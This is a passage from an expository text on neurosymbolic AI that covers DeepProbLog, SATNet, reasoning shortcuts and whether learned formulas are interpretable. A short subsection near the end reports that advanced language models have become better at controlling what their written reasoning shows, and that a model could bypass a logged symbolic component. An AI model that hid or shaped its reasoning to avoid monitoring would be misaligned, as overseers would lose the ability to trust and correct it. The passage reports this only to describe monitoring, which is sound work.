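OccamNet and the Equation Learner (EQL) mostly compute with numbers. Many rules instead concern what can be true together, such as the rule that no row of a Sudoku grid contains the same digit twice. Gradient descent is hard to apply to these rules, as it is to formulas, because they are discrete, and a statement is either true or false. Researchers have made such rules differentiable by replacing true and false with probabilities, directions in space or degrees of truth.

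A readable rule can still mislead if its symbols don't mean what they appear to mean. A rule may contain the symbol "3", but the encoder determines which images count as a 3. *Symbol grounding* is the link between a symbol and the thing it is supposed to stand for. Training on final answers alone does not always establish this link.

### DeepProbLog: probabilities over facts

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends a logic programming language so that neural networks can supply the probabilities of facts. To add two handwritten digits, the programmer writes a single rule: the sum of images X and Y is Z if X shows the digit *m*, Y shows the digit *n*, and Z = *m* + *n*. A neural network turns each image into ten probabilities, one per digit.

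Let *p*(*n*) and *q*(*n*) be the probabilities that the first and second image show the digit *n*. Four pairs of digits add up to 3, so

P(sum = 3) = *p*(0)*q*(3) + *p*(1)*q*(2) + *p*(2)*q*(1) + *p*(3)*q*(0)

This is a weighted sum of the kind in De Smet and De Raedt's definition of neurosymbolic AI.

Suppose the images show a 1 and a 2, and the only label is their sum, 3. For the first image, the network predicts the probabilities *p*(1) = 0.5, *p*(7) = 0.4 and *p*(2) = 0.1. For the second, it predicts *q*(2) = 0.7, *q*(3) = 0.2 and *q*(1) = 0.1. The probability that the sum is 3 is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.36. Its slope with respect to *p*(1) is *q*(2) = 0.7, while its slope with respect to *p*(7) is zero because no digit added to 7 gives 3. If training moves 0.1 of the probability from 7 to 1, the probability of the correct sum rises to 0.43. Ordinary backpropagation uses these slopes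 to compute the gradients for the network's weights.

The program never has to differentiate the addition, because it only uses the addition to determine which products to sum. The encoder can therefore be trained through a discrete rule that follows it, which OccamNet's sampling method cannot do. But the program has to account for every combination that leads to the answer. Compiling them into a circuit of additions and multiplications takes about 0.01 seconds for a digit sum and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game.

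Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared this system with an ordinary network that sorts pairs of images into the 19 possible sums. The percentages of correct sums were:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| 3,000 | 92.2 | 78.3 |
| 300 | 67.2 | 23.6 |

The ordinary network has to learn addition as well as the digits. DeepProbLog's 97.2% accuracy is about what a classifier trained on labelled digits would achieve on pairs. Using the same trained digit network, DeepProbLog also got 93.4% of sums of two-digit numbers correct without further training.

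The rule that a reader sees in such a system is the one the programmer wrote. It explains exactly how the answer follows from the digits, but training adds nothing to it. A programmer can also leave parts of the rule for networks to fill in. For word problems with three numbers, Manhaeve and colleagues had four networks choose the order of the numbers and the operations between them. The system answered up to 96.5% of the problems correctly, and a reader can see the formula it used for each one, such as (12 − 3) + 1.

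### SATNet: rules learned from solved puzzles

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) describes a network meant to learn logical rules. It represents a Sudoku grid with 729 true-or-false variables, one for each possible digit in each of the 81 cells. The rule that a row cannot contain two 5s can then be written as *clauses* such as "the first cell is not 5, or the second cell is not 5". Finding the values that satisfy as many clauses as possible is called the MAXSAT problem. SATNet starts without any of these clauses and learns numerical weights in their place.

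To get gradients, SATNet replaces each variable with a vector of length 1 in a space of about 46 dimensions. Another vector represents "true". If the angle between a variable's vector and the "true" vector is *θ*, the variable is true with probability 1 − *θ*/π. The probability is therefore 100% when the two vectors point in the same direction, 50% when they are at a right angle, and 0% when they point in opposite directions.

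The solver then turns the arrows of the unknown variables to minimise

Σ *c*ᵢⱼ (*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)

The product *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is 1 when two arrows point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. A positive *c*ᵢⱼ therefore favours different truth values for the two variables. Suppose this weight is positive for "the first cell is 5" and "the second cell is 5". If the puzzle gives a 5 in the first cell, the first arrow stays fixed at "true" and pushes the second towards "false". Further weights, between each variable and the "true" arrow, make it possible for neither cell to be a 5.

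Once the arrows have settled, Wang and colleagues can calculate how a small change to a weight or an input would shift them. This calculation gives a gradient that can train both the rules and any network that supplies the inputs.

After training on 9,000 solved puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. An ordinary convolutional network that was told which cells were empty solved 15.1%. When the researchers scrambled the cells so that neighbours were no longer side by side, SATNet still solved 98.3% and the convolutional network solved none.

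Learned rules are much harder to read than to use. In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained SATNet on 4 × 4 Sudoku, and it solved 99.89% of new puzzles. To turn each clause into ordinary logic, they rounded the clause weights to 1, −1 and 0. They tried every possible rounding threshold, but none of the resulting rule sets solved a single test puzzle. Even when the true rules of Sudoku were entered by hand as clause weights, SATNet solved only 53.95% of puzzles.

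Li and colleagues had more success with the pairwise weights *c*ᵢⱼ. They read each one as a weighted statement that two variables are equal or different, and translated all of them into a standard logical format. An exact solver using these rules solved every test puzzle. They also verified that the rules are equivalent to the human ones for puzzles with a unique solution. SATNet had therefore learned correct rules, and its errors came from its approximate solver.

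A program can check the resulting rules, but hardly anyone could read them. The original 9 × 9 network has 300 extra variables for intermediate results and translates into about 1.6 million clauses if none of its weights is zero. Li and colleagues removed small weights during training to reduce that number.

### Degrees of truth

Another way to get slopes is to let a statement be partly true. In *Neural Reasoning Networks*, Carrow, Erwin and colleagues (2025) build classifiers for tables of data from units that compute a graded AND or a graded OR:

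AND = 1 − Σ |*w*ⱼ|(1 − *x*ⱼ)

OR = Σ |*w*ⱼ| *x*ⱼ

Each *x*ⱼ is a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and the unit clips its result to the same range. With weights of 1 and inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.7 and OR gives 1. If all inputs are 0 or 1, the units match ordinary logic. A negative weight negates its input, so the unit uses 1 − *x*ⱼ instead of *x*ⱼ.

Backpropagation trains the weights. When progress stalls, the program also removes conditions with low weights and tries others, favoring columns of the table that have helped before. To explain a prediction, it collects the conditions that hold for that case and merges them into one list. In a test on Californian house prices, it explained an above-median prediction with eight conditions, including an average of more than 6.986 rooms, a median income between 5.349 and 6.091, and a location just east of Los Angeles.

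On 22 datasets, these networks did about as well as XGBoost and random forests, which also combine many decision trees. These networks needed about 1,000 weights, compared with 62,000 for ordinary networks. Their explanations had 14.8 conditions on average, which is a lot to keep in mind. Carrow and colleagues did not test whether people find the explanations useful, and Stan and colleagues found that such studies are scarce throughout the field.

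Tables have named columns, so the symbols in these rules already have meanings. For images, an encoder has to supply the meanings. In *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) first train an encoder on labelled *concepts*, such as the digit in an image or the colour of a bird's wing. A second network classifies the image from these concepts. Its loss penalizes the entropy of the concepts' importance, which is lowest when a single concept has all the weight. After training, a program rounds the concepts and the second network's outputs to true or false, lists the combinations in a truth table, and converts the table into a rule.

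For odd and even digits, the program found the rule a person would give: a digit is odd if it is a 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. Such a rule describes the rounded network, which may differ from the real one. Barbiero and colleagues measured how often the rule and the network agreed on new cases. Agreement was above 99% for digits and birds, 91% for classifying countries as democracies, and 79% for predicting the survival of intensive-care patients. A doctor who relied on the survival rule would therefore be wrong about the network's prediction for about one patient in five.

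Rounding can change an answer because the graded operations don't always match the rounded ones. If two conditions are each true to degree 0.7, rounding them first makes both true, so AND is true. But Carrow and colleagues' AND, with weights of 1, gives 0.4, which rounds to false. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2026) avoids this by using the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR. The minimum here is 0.7, which rounds to true. With these operations, rounding before or after the calculation always gives the same result (unless a value is exactly 0.5), so the extracted rule is exactly as accurate as the network. Training stalls more easily with minimum and maximum, so Bizzaro and Daniele add random noise.

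### When the rule is right and the symbols are wrong

Consider a system that receives images of two lamps and has to report whether exactly one of them is on. The rule is *a* XOR *b*, which is true when exactly one of *a* and *b* is true. The encoder should output 1 for a lamp that is on and 0 for one that is off, but the only labels are the final answers. Suppose training produces an encoder that does the opposite:

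| Lamps | Correct symbols | XOR | Flipped symbols | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| off, on | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| on, off | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| on, on | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every answer is correct because XOR is true when *a* + *b* is odd, and flipping both symbols changes the sum to 2 − (*a* + *b*), which is odd in exactly the same cases. Applying the right rule to wrong symbols in this way is a *reasoning shortcut*, a solution that gives correct final answers although the internal symbols do not have their intended meanings.

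More training examples of the same kind don't correct an encoder that swaps on and off. If the encoder gives the lamps probabilities *p* and *q* of being on, the probability of a true XOR is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* and *q* with 1 − *q* leaves this unchanged, so the flipped encoder has the same loss as the correct one. The mistake shows up when somebody reuses the flipped encoder, for example in an alarm that should go off when both lamps are on but instead goes off when both are off.

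Other rules leave more or less room for such errors. The following counts assume that one encoder handles all the images and treats all images of the same thing alike:

| What the training examples specify | Encoders that fit all of them | Example of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| the sum of two digits, for all pairs | 1 | none |
| the sum of two digits, always one even and one odd | 2 | swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on |
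| that a third image shows the sum of two digits | 2 | reads every image as 0 |
| *a* XOR *b* | 2 | flips both symbols |
| whether a complete Sudoku grid is valid | 362,880 | swaps 3 and 7 everywhere |
| whether a digit is odd or even | 9,765,625 | reads every odd digit as 1 |

The first row shows why DeepProbLog could learn the digits from their sums. If two images show the same digit *d*, their sum is 2*d*, and the encoder can only get this right by reading each as *d*. The second row has no such pairs, so an encoder can read every even digit as one too high and every odd digit as one too low, and the errors cancel.

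The case in the third row occurred when Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on three images, the last showing the sum of the first two. The network soon classified every digit as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. They added a penalty for predicting some digits much more often than others. Training still collapsed to zeros at the lowest penalty setting, sometimes succeeded at a middle setting, and always succeeded at the highest. This penalty would not help with the lamps, since flipped symbols can be as evenly balanced as correct ones.

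They also tested a task much like XOR. Each image showed two coins, and the label stated only whether they had the same side up. Two networks each had to pick a coin and read it as heads or tails. Four solutions give correct answers, because the networks can swap coins, and both can also swap heads and tails. In some experiments, a few extra examples also gave the side of one coin. The researchers ran each experiment 100 times and counted how the runs ended:

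| Extra labelled examples | Runs with the intended symbols | Runs with other symbols but correct answers | Runs without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 33 | 56 |
| 5 | 40 | 21 | 39 |
| 10 | 92 | 1 | 7 |
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

Without labels, three quarters of the successful runs ended in an unintended solution, as expected if all four solutions are equally likely. Ten labels nearly eliminated unintended solutions and made training much more reliable. One reason may be that the slopes are zero when both networks output 0.5, because changing *p* has no effect on the answer when *q* = 0.5.

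### Did SATNet learn the digits?

Wang and colleagues also gave SATNet Sudoku puzzles as images of handwritten digits. An image network read each cell and passed its probabilities to SATNet, and both parts trained together. The system solved 63.2% of new puzzles. This was close to the best possible result, because the image network could be expected to read all the given digits correctly in only about 75% of puzzles. The result suggested that the system had learned to recognize the digits and the rules of Sudoku at the same time, without labels for the individual images.

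Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023, first presented in 2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that SATNet had received the digit labels by accident. The loss compared all 81 output cells with the solution, including the cells given in the puzzle. This is harmless when the puzzle consists of numbers, because SATNet copies the given digits and their error is zero. When the puzzle consists of images, SATNet copies the image network's predictions for those cells to the output, and the loss compares each prediction with the correct digit, as in ordinary training on labelled digits.

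Chang and colleagues ran the original program ten times, then again with the given cells left out of the loss. The average percentages of new puzzles solved were:

| Cells in the loss | Puzzles as numbers | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| all 81 | 97.6 | 11.9 |
| only the empty ones | 97.6 | 0.0 |

Without the leaked labels, the image network never classified digits better than chance. Even with them, eight of the ten runs failed completely. The other two did about as well on the training puzzles as Wang and colleagues had reported, so the original figure probably came from a run that happened to work. In the successful runs, SATNet began to solve puzzles only after the image network had learned the digits from the leaked labels. SATNet's result on images was therefore not evidence of symbol grounding, though its result on numerical puzzles still holds.

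The researchers also proposed a much easier test, in which the system sees one digit and has to switch on one of ten outputs. An image network recognises the digit, and SATNet learns which output belongs to it. With poorly chosen settings, SATNet did little better than guessing, while an ordinary network averaged 72%. SATNet reached 99% after Chang and colleagues changed the image network's output function and made it learn more slowly than the logic. Passing this test still doesn't determine what the symbols between the image network and SATNet mean, because the image network can use its ten symbols in any order, provided that SATNet learns the matching order.

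In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) repaired the system without adding labels for the given cells. They first used a program that sorts digit images into groups by shape, with about 95% accuracy, and trained the image network to reproduce the groups. The system could then tell the groups apart but couldn't identify which one contained the 3s. The rules of Sudoku don't provide that information, since they hold under any renumbering of the digits, so they used the answers for the empty cells. They added a loss that matches the groups to the digits in those answers while SATNet learns the rules. Once the match was clear, they held it fixed and trained the whole system together.

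This raised the share of solved puzzles from zero to 64.8%, about the same as the original claim. If one misread digit ruins a puzzle, the image network must have read nearly 99% of digits correctly by the end, so the joint training probably improved on the initial groups. The repair depends on digits falling into natural groups by shape, and some kinds of symbols don't. Bizzaro and Daniele say SATNet's grounding problem has been only partly alleviated.

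### Detecting and preventing shortcuts

In 2023, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues gave the first systematic account of reasoning shortcuts. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), they identified four key conditions under which shortcuts arise. In the examples above, the outcome depended on the rule (XOR or a sum), which pairs occurred in training, the penalties in the loss, and how the networks divided up the input.

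The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. In the lamp example, one label is enough in principle to tell the correct encoder from the flipped one, although the coin experiment needed about ten to work reliably. Larger sets of symbols need more. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) criticises an earlier remedy for requiring dense labels on many examples, which can be expensive. It proposes *prototypes*, typical examples that anchor each symbol, and the network assigns an image to the symbol whose prototype it most resembles. This method needs very few labels and worked well on rsbench, a collection of tasks designed to encourage shortcuts. The supporting theory assumes that inputs with the same meaning form clusters inside the network, much as Topan and colleagues' method needs digits to form groups.

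Another task that uses the same symbols can take the place of labels. If the lamp system must also report whether both lamps are on, the flipped encoder gives wrong answers whenever the lamps match, so only the correct encoder fits both tasks. The extra task helps only if flipping both symbols changes some of its answers, so asking whether the two lamps are in the same state would not help. Marconato and colleagues found that when a system learns tasks one after another, shortcuts persist unless it also rehearses the symbols it learned earlier.

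Without labels or extra tasks, a system can still indicate that its symbols are uncertain. BEARS, a 2024 method, does this with Bayesian estimates. Many neurosymbolic systems can't express the right kind of uncertainty because they treat the symbols as independent. Suppose the first lamp is on and the second is off. Training only on XOR gives no basis for choosing the symbols 1, 0 over 0, 1, so the system should give each pair a probability of one half. But if it treats the lamps as independent and gives each a probability of one half, it also gives 1, 1 and 0, 0 a quarter each, and the XOR is correct only half the time. A system that treats the symbols as independent can be certain of the correct XOR only by assigning all the probability to one pair, so its high confidence in the symbols is not evidence that they are correct.

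Designers can also look for shortcuts before training. The rsbench collection includes procedures that formally verify whether a task allows them, and *Constraint-Based Analysis* studies how much computation it takes to decide this for a given set of rules. For small cases, the check can be done by hand, as in the table of encoders above. Testing the finished system's final answers can't replace this check, because a system that uses a shortcut gets those answers right by definition. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts.

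The problem gets worse when the system learns the rule as well as the symbols. It could flip only the first lamp and learn the rule "both symbols are equal". Its answers would again all be correct, but now the rule would be wrong too. Researchers call this a *joint reasoning shortcut*. The digit-adding system that Kim and colleagues built with an EQL network had a similar fault in its third run, when the encoder learned an inverse sine and the formula undid it with a sine. A 2025 result shows that, for some systems that learn both parts, if the designers can rule out every joint shortcut in which each input always gets the same symbols, they have also ruled out all the others.

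## What a reader can and cannot learn from the formula

A reasoning shortcut can make a correct rule misleading because the rule's symbols stand for the wrong things. When the symbols have their intended meanings, a reader can do several things with the formula that a long list of weights doesn't allow.

### What a reader gains

The formula is the exact computation that the calculator performs. Dugan and colleagues print a sample reply in which OccamLLM receives the prompt "7^4=". The calculator immediately puts 2401 into the reply, and Llama then adds that 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2401. Llama wrote these multiplications after the answer, so they did not produce it. The calculator raised 7 to the power of 4 in one operation, since none of its other 31 expression graphs gives 2401 from these two numbers. The printed answer differs from the formula's value only by rounding. For exponentials, the average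 relative error was 0.3%, mainly because a reply shows a limited number of digits, and every answer still counted as correct.

A reader can also predict the formula's value on new inputs by hand, without running the model. OccamNet's fit to American manufacturing data was *K*⁰·²⁴⁹ *L*⁰·⁷⁵⁴, where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. If both double, the predicted output grows by a factor of 2^(0.249 + 0.754), or about 2.004. The formula can't show whether a real economy would also double its output.

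A reader can also check a formula's units. In a formula for distance, the terms *vt* and *at*²/2 are both in metres if *v* is a speed, *a* an acceleration and *t* a time. The sum *v* + *at*² adds metres per second to metres, so it must be wrong however well it fits the data. OccamNet can make this check during training, though Dugan and colleagues didn't use the option in their experiments. The program stores each unit as a list of powers, so a force in kg·m/s² becomes [1, 1, −2]. Two quantities can be added only if their lists are identical, and the input to a sine must have a list of zeros. The program gives any formula that breaks these rules a negative fitness without running it on the data. But a fitted constant may have any units, so *cv* + *at*² passes the check.

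A formula also allows a reader to work out bounds that hold for every input in a range. *Interval arithmetic* does this by replacing each number with a range and computing the range of each result. Suppose *x*₂ lies between 0 and 3 and *x*₁ can be anything. For the running example, 2 sin(*x*₁) *x*₂ + 1, the steps are:

| Expression | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| sin *x*₁ | −1 | 1 |
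| sin(*x*₁) · *x*₂ | −3 | 3 |
| 2 sin(*x*₁) · *x*₂ | −6 | 6 |
| 2 sin(*x*₁) · *x*₂ + 1 | −5 | 7 |

The output therefore never exceeds 7, which testing a finite number of inputs could not establish on its own. The method also works on ordinary networks, but the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to be useful. The computed range always includes every possible output, but it can be too wide even for short formulas, because the method treats repeated variables as unrelated. For *x* − *x* with *x* between 0 and 1, it gives a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0.

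A reader can often also see from the formula how the function behaves at extreme inputs. For example, one of OccamNet's test targets, (*x*² + *x*)/(*x* + 2), equals *x* − 1 + 2/(*x* + 2), so it approaches *x* − 1 as *x* grows.

Someone who understands a formula can change it deliberately. For a mass on a spring, Kim and colleagues' system learned a formula containing the term 0.0133*z*², which has no physical counterpart. A person who knows the law can delete that term and keep the rest. Editing an ordinary network this way is much riskier because each weight usually takes part in many computations. In OccamLLM, an engineer could add a rule that sets the probability of exponentiation to zero after the decoder has chosen its weights. The calculator could then never raise a number to a power, but Llama could still write the result itself. If an encoder and a formula were trained together, the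 encoder may need more training after an edit because it has adapted to the old formula.

With OccamNet, a reader can see the probabilities of alternative formulas as well as the chosen one. OccamLLM's calculator has only 32 graphs, so a program can list the probability of each one whenever the calculator runs. Suppose the two graphs for 6 + 7 have a total probability of 0.7 and the two for 6 × 7 have 0.3. The reply would contain 13, but the list would show that 42 was a serious candidate. The 0.7 is how often the network would sample 6 + 7. It would measure confidence only if formulas with that probability were right about 70% of the time, and neither OccamNet paper tests this.

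### How long is too long

These gains shrink as the formula grows. A formula's length is usually measured by the number of nodes in its expression tree, where every primitive, variable and constant counts as one, so 6 + 7 has three nodes. In a typical example, the genetic-programming paper *GESR* (2026) caps formulas at 80 nodes, averages the node count over 20 runs per problem, and treats a low count as a sign of interpretability.

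Researchers have not agreed on how large a formula can be and still be readable. *Traffic Modelling and Prediction via Symbolic Regression on Road Sensor Data* (2020) covers 200 formulas for predicting traffic at four junctions. Most of their trees were two to six levels deep. The largest had 49 nodes on 32 levels, and the paper considers even that one acceptable for a human user, based on the size and structure of the trees. This seems optimistic, because a formula with so few nodes per level must be largely a chain of nested operations, and a reader would have to follow about thirty of them in order. It is still far smaller than the MorphingNet formula, which has 519 constants. Aldeia counts needless growth of formulas among the long-standing problems of symbolic regression, and developed a method that looks for parts of formulas with nearly the same outputs, so that a shorter part can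 replace a longer one.

The node count is also a crude measure of interpretability. Each variable's effect is easy to see in a sum of 20 variables, which has 39 nodes, while sin(exp(*x*₀) sin *x*₁) has only six nodes but is nearly impossible to predict without a calculator. At *x*₁ = 1, raising *x*₀ from 5 to 5.025 changes the result from −0.70 to 0.69. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) strictly limits formula size, but describes interpretation as "mostly subjective" and says it also depends on how intuitive the parts are, how many inputs appear and what they mean.

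Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, object to size limits for a different reason. Formulas with more variables have to be longer, so a strict limit restricts symbolic regression to problems with few variables. Without a strict limit, researchers have to call very large equations interpretable. They propose judging a formula by whether a person can understand its parts separately and then combine them. The sum of 20 variables passes this test easily, but a reader can understand each part of the nested sine and still have little idea how the whole formula behaves.

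Forcing a formula to be short can remove something that matters. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, ran the search program PySR on data generated by

√(*x*₀² + (*x*₁*x*₂ − 1/(*x*₁*x*₃))²)

It consistently returned *x*₁*x*₂, which has three nodes and accounts for 99.7% of the variation. This formula summarizes the data very well, but a reader would wrongly conclude from it that *x*₀ and *x*₃ have no effect.

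### Equal formulas that look different

Dugan and colleagues once asked OccamNet for the cosine function without giving it a cosine. It had sine, addition and division, along with the constants 2 and π. They expected sin(*x* + π/2). In the eight of ten runs that succeeded, OccamNet always returned

sin(2*x*)/(2 sin *x*)

This equals cos *x* wherever it is defined, but it becomes 0/0 at every multiple of π, including *x* = 0, where the cosine is 1. Randomly chosen training points almost never fall exactly on these values, so the fitness doesn't reflect the difference. The researchers don't explain the preference. One possible reason is that this formula uses sin *x* twice in its denominator, and the network draws formulas with reused results more often than their stated probabilities suggest.

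A reader who doesn't know the trigonometric identity would learn little from this formula and might expect the output to become infinite near zero. Interval arithmetic can't bound the output either, because the denominator's range, from −2 to 2, includes zero. When the same function is written as cos *x*, its bounds of −1 and 1 are obvious. A person's ability to check the formula therefore depends on how it is written. A computer algebra program can often find a better form if it includes the right identity.

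Rewriting can also expose faults. On a dataset with 488 examples, one of OccamNet's best fits was

*y* = *s* · *s* / (*s* + (*x*₃ + *x*₁) + (*x*₁ + *x*₃)), with *s* = sin *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₁

Written out in full as a tree, this has 28 nodes. With *t* for *x*₁ + *x*₃, it becomes

*y* = (sin *x*₂ + *t*)²/(sin *x*₂ + 3*t*)

Once the formula is simplified, a reader can see that *x*₁ and *x*₃ matter only through their sum, and that the output becomes infinite as sin *x*₂ approaches −3*t* (unless both are zero). At *t* = 0.1, moving sin *x*₂ from −0.29 to −0.31 changes the prediction from 3.6 to −4.4. The researchers had normalised the data, and if this centred the inputs on zero, ordinary cases could fall near the values where the output becomes infinite. An average test error might not reveal this problem.

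### Three questions about one answer

Even a short formula in its clearest form covers only part of a larger system. In another of Dugan and colleagues' sample replies, Adam answers 6 questions correctly in the first half of a trivia game and 3 in the second, and each is worth 59.08 points. Llama writes 6 + 3 and the calculator fills in 9. Llama then writes 9 * 59.08, and the calculator fills in 531.720. A person might ask three questions about that last number:

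| Question | Answer | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Which operation produced it? | multiplication | the graph that OccamNet used |
| On which numbers? | 9 and 59.08 | the output of the hand-written parser |
| Why multiplication? | no readable answer | Llama's hidden states and the decoder |

The first two answers are exact, and a reader can trace the 9 back to 6 + 3 in the same way. For the third, a plausible guess is that the decoder follows the asterisk in the text. An engineer could test this by changing the asterisk to a plus and checking whether the calculator then returns 68.08. Even a clear result would not explain why Llama wrote an asterisk, which depends on how a network with 8 billion weights processes a story about a trivia game.

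Suppose Llama had misread the story and written 6 − 3. The calculator would have returned 3 and then 177.24. The answer would be wrong even though the record of both operations was accurate. Someone who compared the record with the question would find the faulty step immediately, which is an advantage over a system that outputs only 177.24. The record wouldn't show why Llama misread the story or which other stories it would misread in the same way.

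The other systems have the same limit. A reader can't learn from the photograph classifier's rule what feature 1838 responds to. OccamLLM's switch outputs a readable number between 0 and 1, but the reason for that number is again in the hidden states. The calculator easily meets the definition of interpretability given at the beginning, but OccamLLM as a whole does not, because a reader can't predict which operation it will select for a new sentence, even though they can tell which arithmetic it did.

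### Do people understand simple models better?

Both OccamNet papers call their formulas interpretable, but neither tests this on people. In the original paper, Dugan and colleagues describe their fits to real data as short and easy to comprehend, based on their own impression. In the OccamLLM paper, "interpretable" is a column in a table comparing methods. Dugan and colleagues also suggest there that OccamNet's interpretability makes it easier for the decoder to control, but this is a hypothesis about training a network, not about human readers.

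The best-known experiments on people used simpler models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Participants saw either the model's weights or only its predictions, and all versions made the same predictions. People who could see the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they were no more likely to follow the model when that would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

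This supports one of the gains described above, prediction by hand, but is a reason for caution about the others. People who can check a formula for faults may still not do so while they are busy making a decision. The ordinary user of a readable model may therefore benefit less than an engineer who audits it.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) describes a test in which people chose between black-box models, whose workings they couldn't see, using explanations from several methods. Some participants got a placebo explanation instead. All else being equal, people did best with the simplest method, ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. This agrees with Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' result on prediction. But overall the explanations helped only slightly, and they sometimes led to worse decisions.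 The explanations described a separate model, so the result is better evidence about the value of simplicity than about the value of a built-in formula.

An explanation that is too complicated can do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports experiments in which people learned simple two-player games, some of them with the help of logical rules that a program had learned. The paper proposes limits on what people can absorb. One limit concerns the number of possible rule sets,

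*B* = *mⁿ p*^((1+*j*)*n*)

where *n* is the number of rules, *m* the number of rule templates, *p* the number of named relations and *j* the maximum number of conditions per rule. With four templates, six relations and two conditions, there are 864 possibilities for one rule and about 746,000 for two. The other limit concerns the mental effort of applying a rule, which the paper estimates by counting symbols. A move between two states costs 3, while a full description of a nine-square board costs 10. People who received rules within the limits did better than people who learned alone. Those whose rules exceeded the limits did worse than people with no help at all.

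In a 2020 survey by Marco Virgolin and colleagues, more than 300 people answered questions about formulas, such as what a formula returns for a given input. Longer formulas were harder, but functions such as sines and logarithms added more difficulty than extra sums and products, especially when one was nested inside another. Such formulas are common among OccamNet's fits to real data. The survey suggests that a formula like the six-node nested sine is harder to understand than its node count implies.

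More recent work has partly replaced human readers with language models. Mayrhuber and colleagues observe that even fairly small formulas can be hard to understand for experts without a strong mathematical background. They had one copy of Llama 3 8B describe a formula in words and a second copy reconstruct the formula from the description. A description passed if the outputs of the two formulas stayed within 2% of the data's standard deviation of each other on 200 test inputs. If it failed, the first copy wrote a more detailed description, with up to five levels of detail in all.

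Of 250 runs on formulas with 3 to 17 nodes, 84% eventually passed. On the hardest dataset, where the formulas had 12 to 17 nodes, only 62% did. Formula length only weakly predicted how much detail the description needed (correlation 0.28). On four of the five datasets, the language model accounted for more of the variation, since it could need different levels of detail for the same formula.

The second copy can recover a formula's constants only if the description contains them, so a passing description may be little more than the formula in words. The test shows that the description is accurate, but Mayrhuber and colleagues leave to future work whether it helps experts. Passing also doesn't mean that the formula fits the data well. On one dataset, the formulas explained as little as 12% of the variation, and 90% of their descriptions still passed.

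### Should models be readable from the start?

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation that agreed with a black box on every input could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong on some inputs, and the user usually doesn't know which ones.

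Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. For tables of data with meaningful columns, many different models often perform about equally well, so there is a fair chance that one of them is simple. One of Rudin's examples is predicting whether people will be arrested again within two years. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use and whose formula is secret. With the short list, a defendant can check whether the court has used the right age and criminal record.

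Some critics deny that any type of model is readable by nature. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argued in 2016 that a long list of rules or a weighted sum of thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network. This is a fair objection to calling a whole type of model interpretable, but it doesn't affect Rudin's three rules, which anyone can follow. The experiments with apartment prices raise a more serious problem, because people didn't make better use of the model even though it was readable.

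The evidence is mixed on whether readable models are less accurate. XGBoost usually beat OccamNet on real data, but Carrow and colleagues' logical networks did about as well as XGBoost. OccamNet's poor results therefore don't show that all readable models would do poorly.

Rudin's position is harder to defend for images because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin and colleagues have built networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures, such as one bird's head with another's. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that small changes, including traces of image compression, could make such a network match parts that look quite different to a person. As with the encoder problem, the comparison was readable, but the network's measure of similarity differed from a person's.

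Rudin's argument is therefore strongest when a formula works directly on named quantities, as in OccamNet's fits to tables or EQL's equations of motion. It supports OccamLLM much less. OccamLLM's calculator is fully readable, but a black box decides what to calculate, so the model as a whole isn't readable in Rudin's sense.

### A limited use in oversight

People who oversee advanced language models rely partly on the reasoning the models write out. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that this reasoning is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A symbolic component could provide a record that doesn't depend on what the model writes, because ordinary code would log the operation and its inputs. The reply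 to "7^4=" is a harmless example of the difference. But the log would cover only the steps that pass through the component, and a model that can do the same calculation internally could bypass it. The log would also miss most of what overseers worry about, such as a model's plans, because there is no formula for these.

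## Formulas built in compared with formulas fitted afterwards

OccamNet and the Equation Learner contain formulas by design. Symbolic distillation fits one after training, in five steps:

1. Engineers train an ordinary network.
2. They run it on sample data and record the inputs and outputs of one part.
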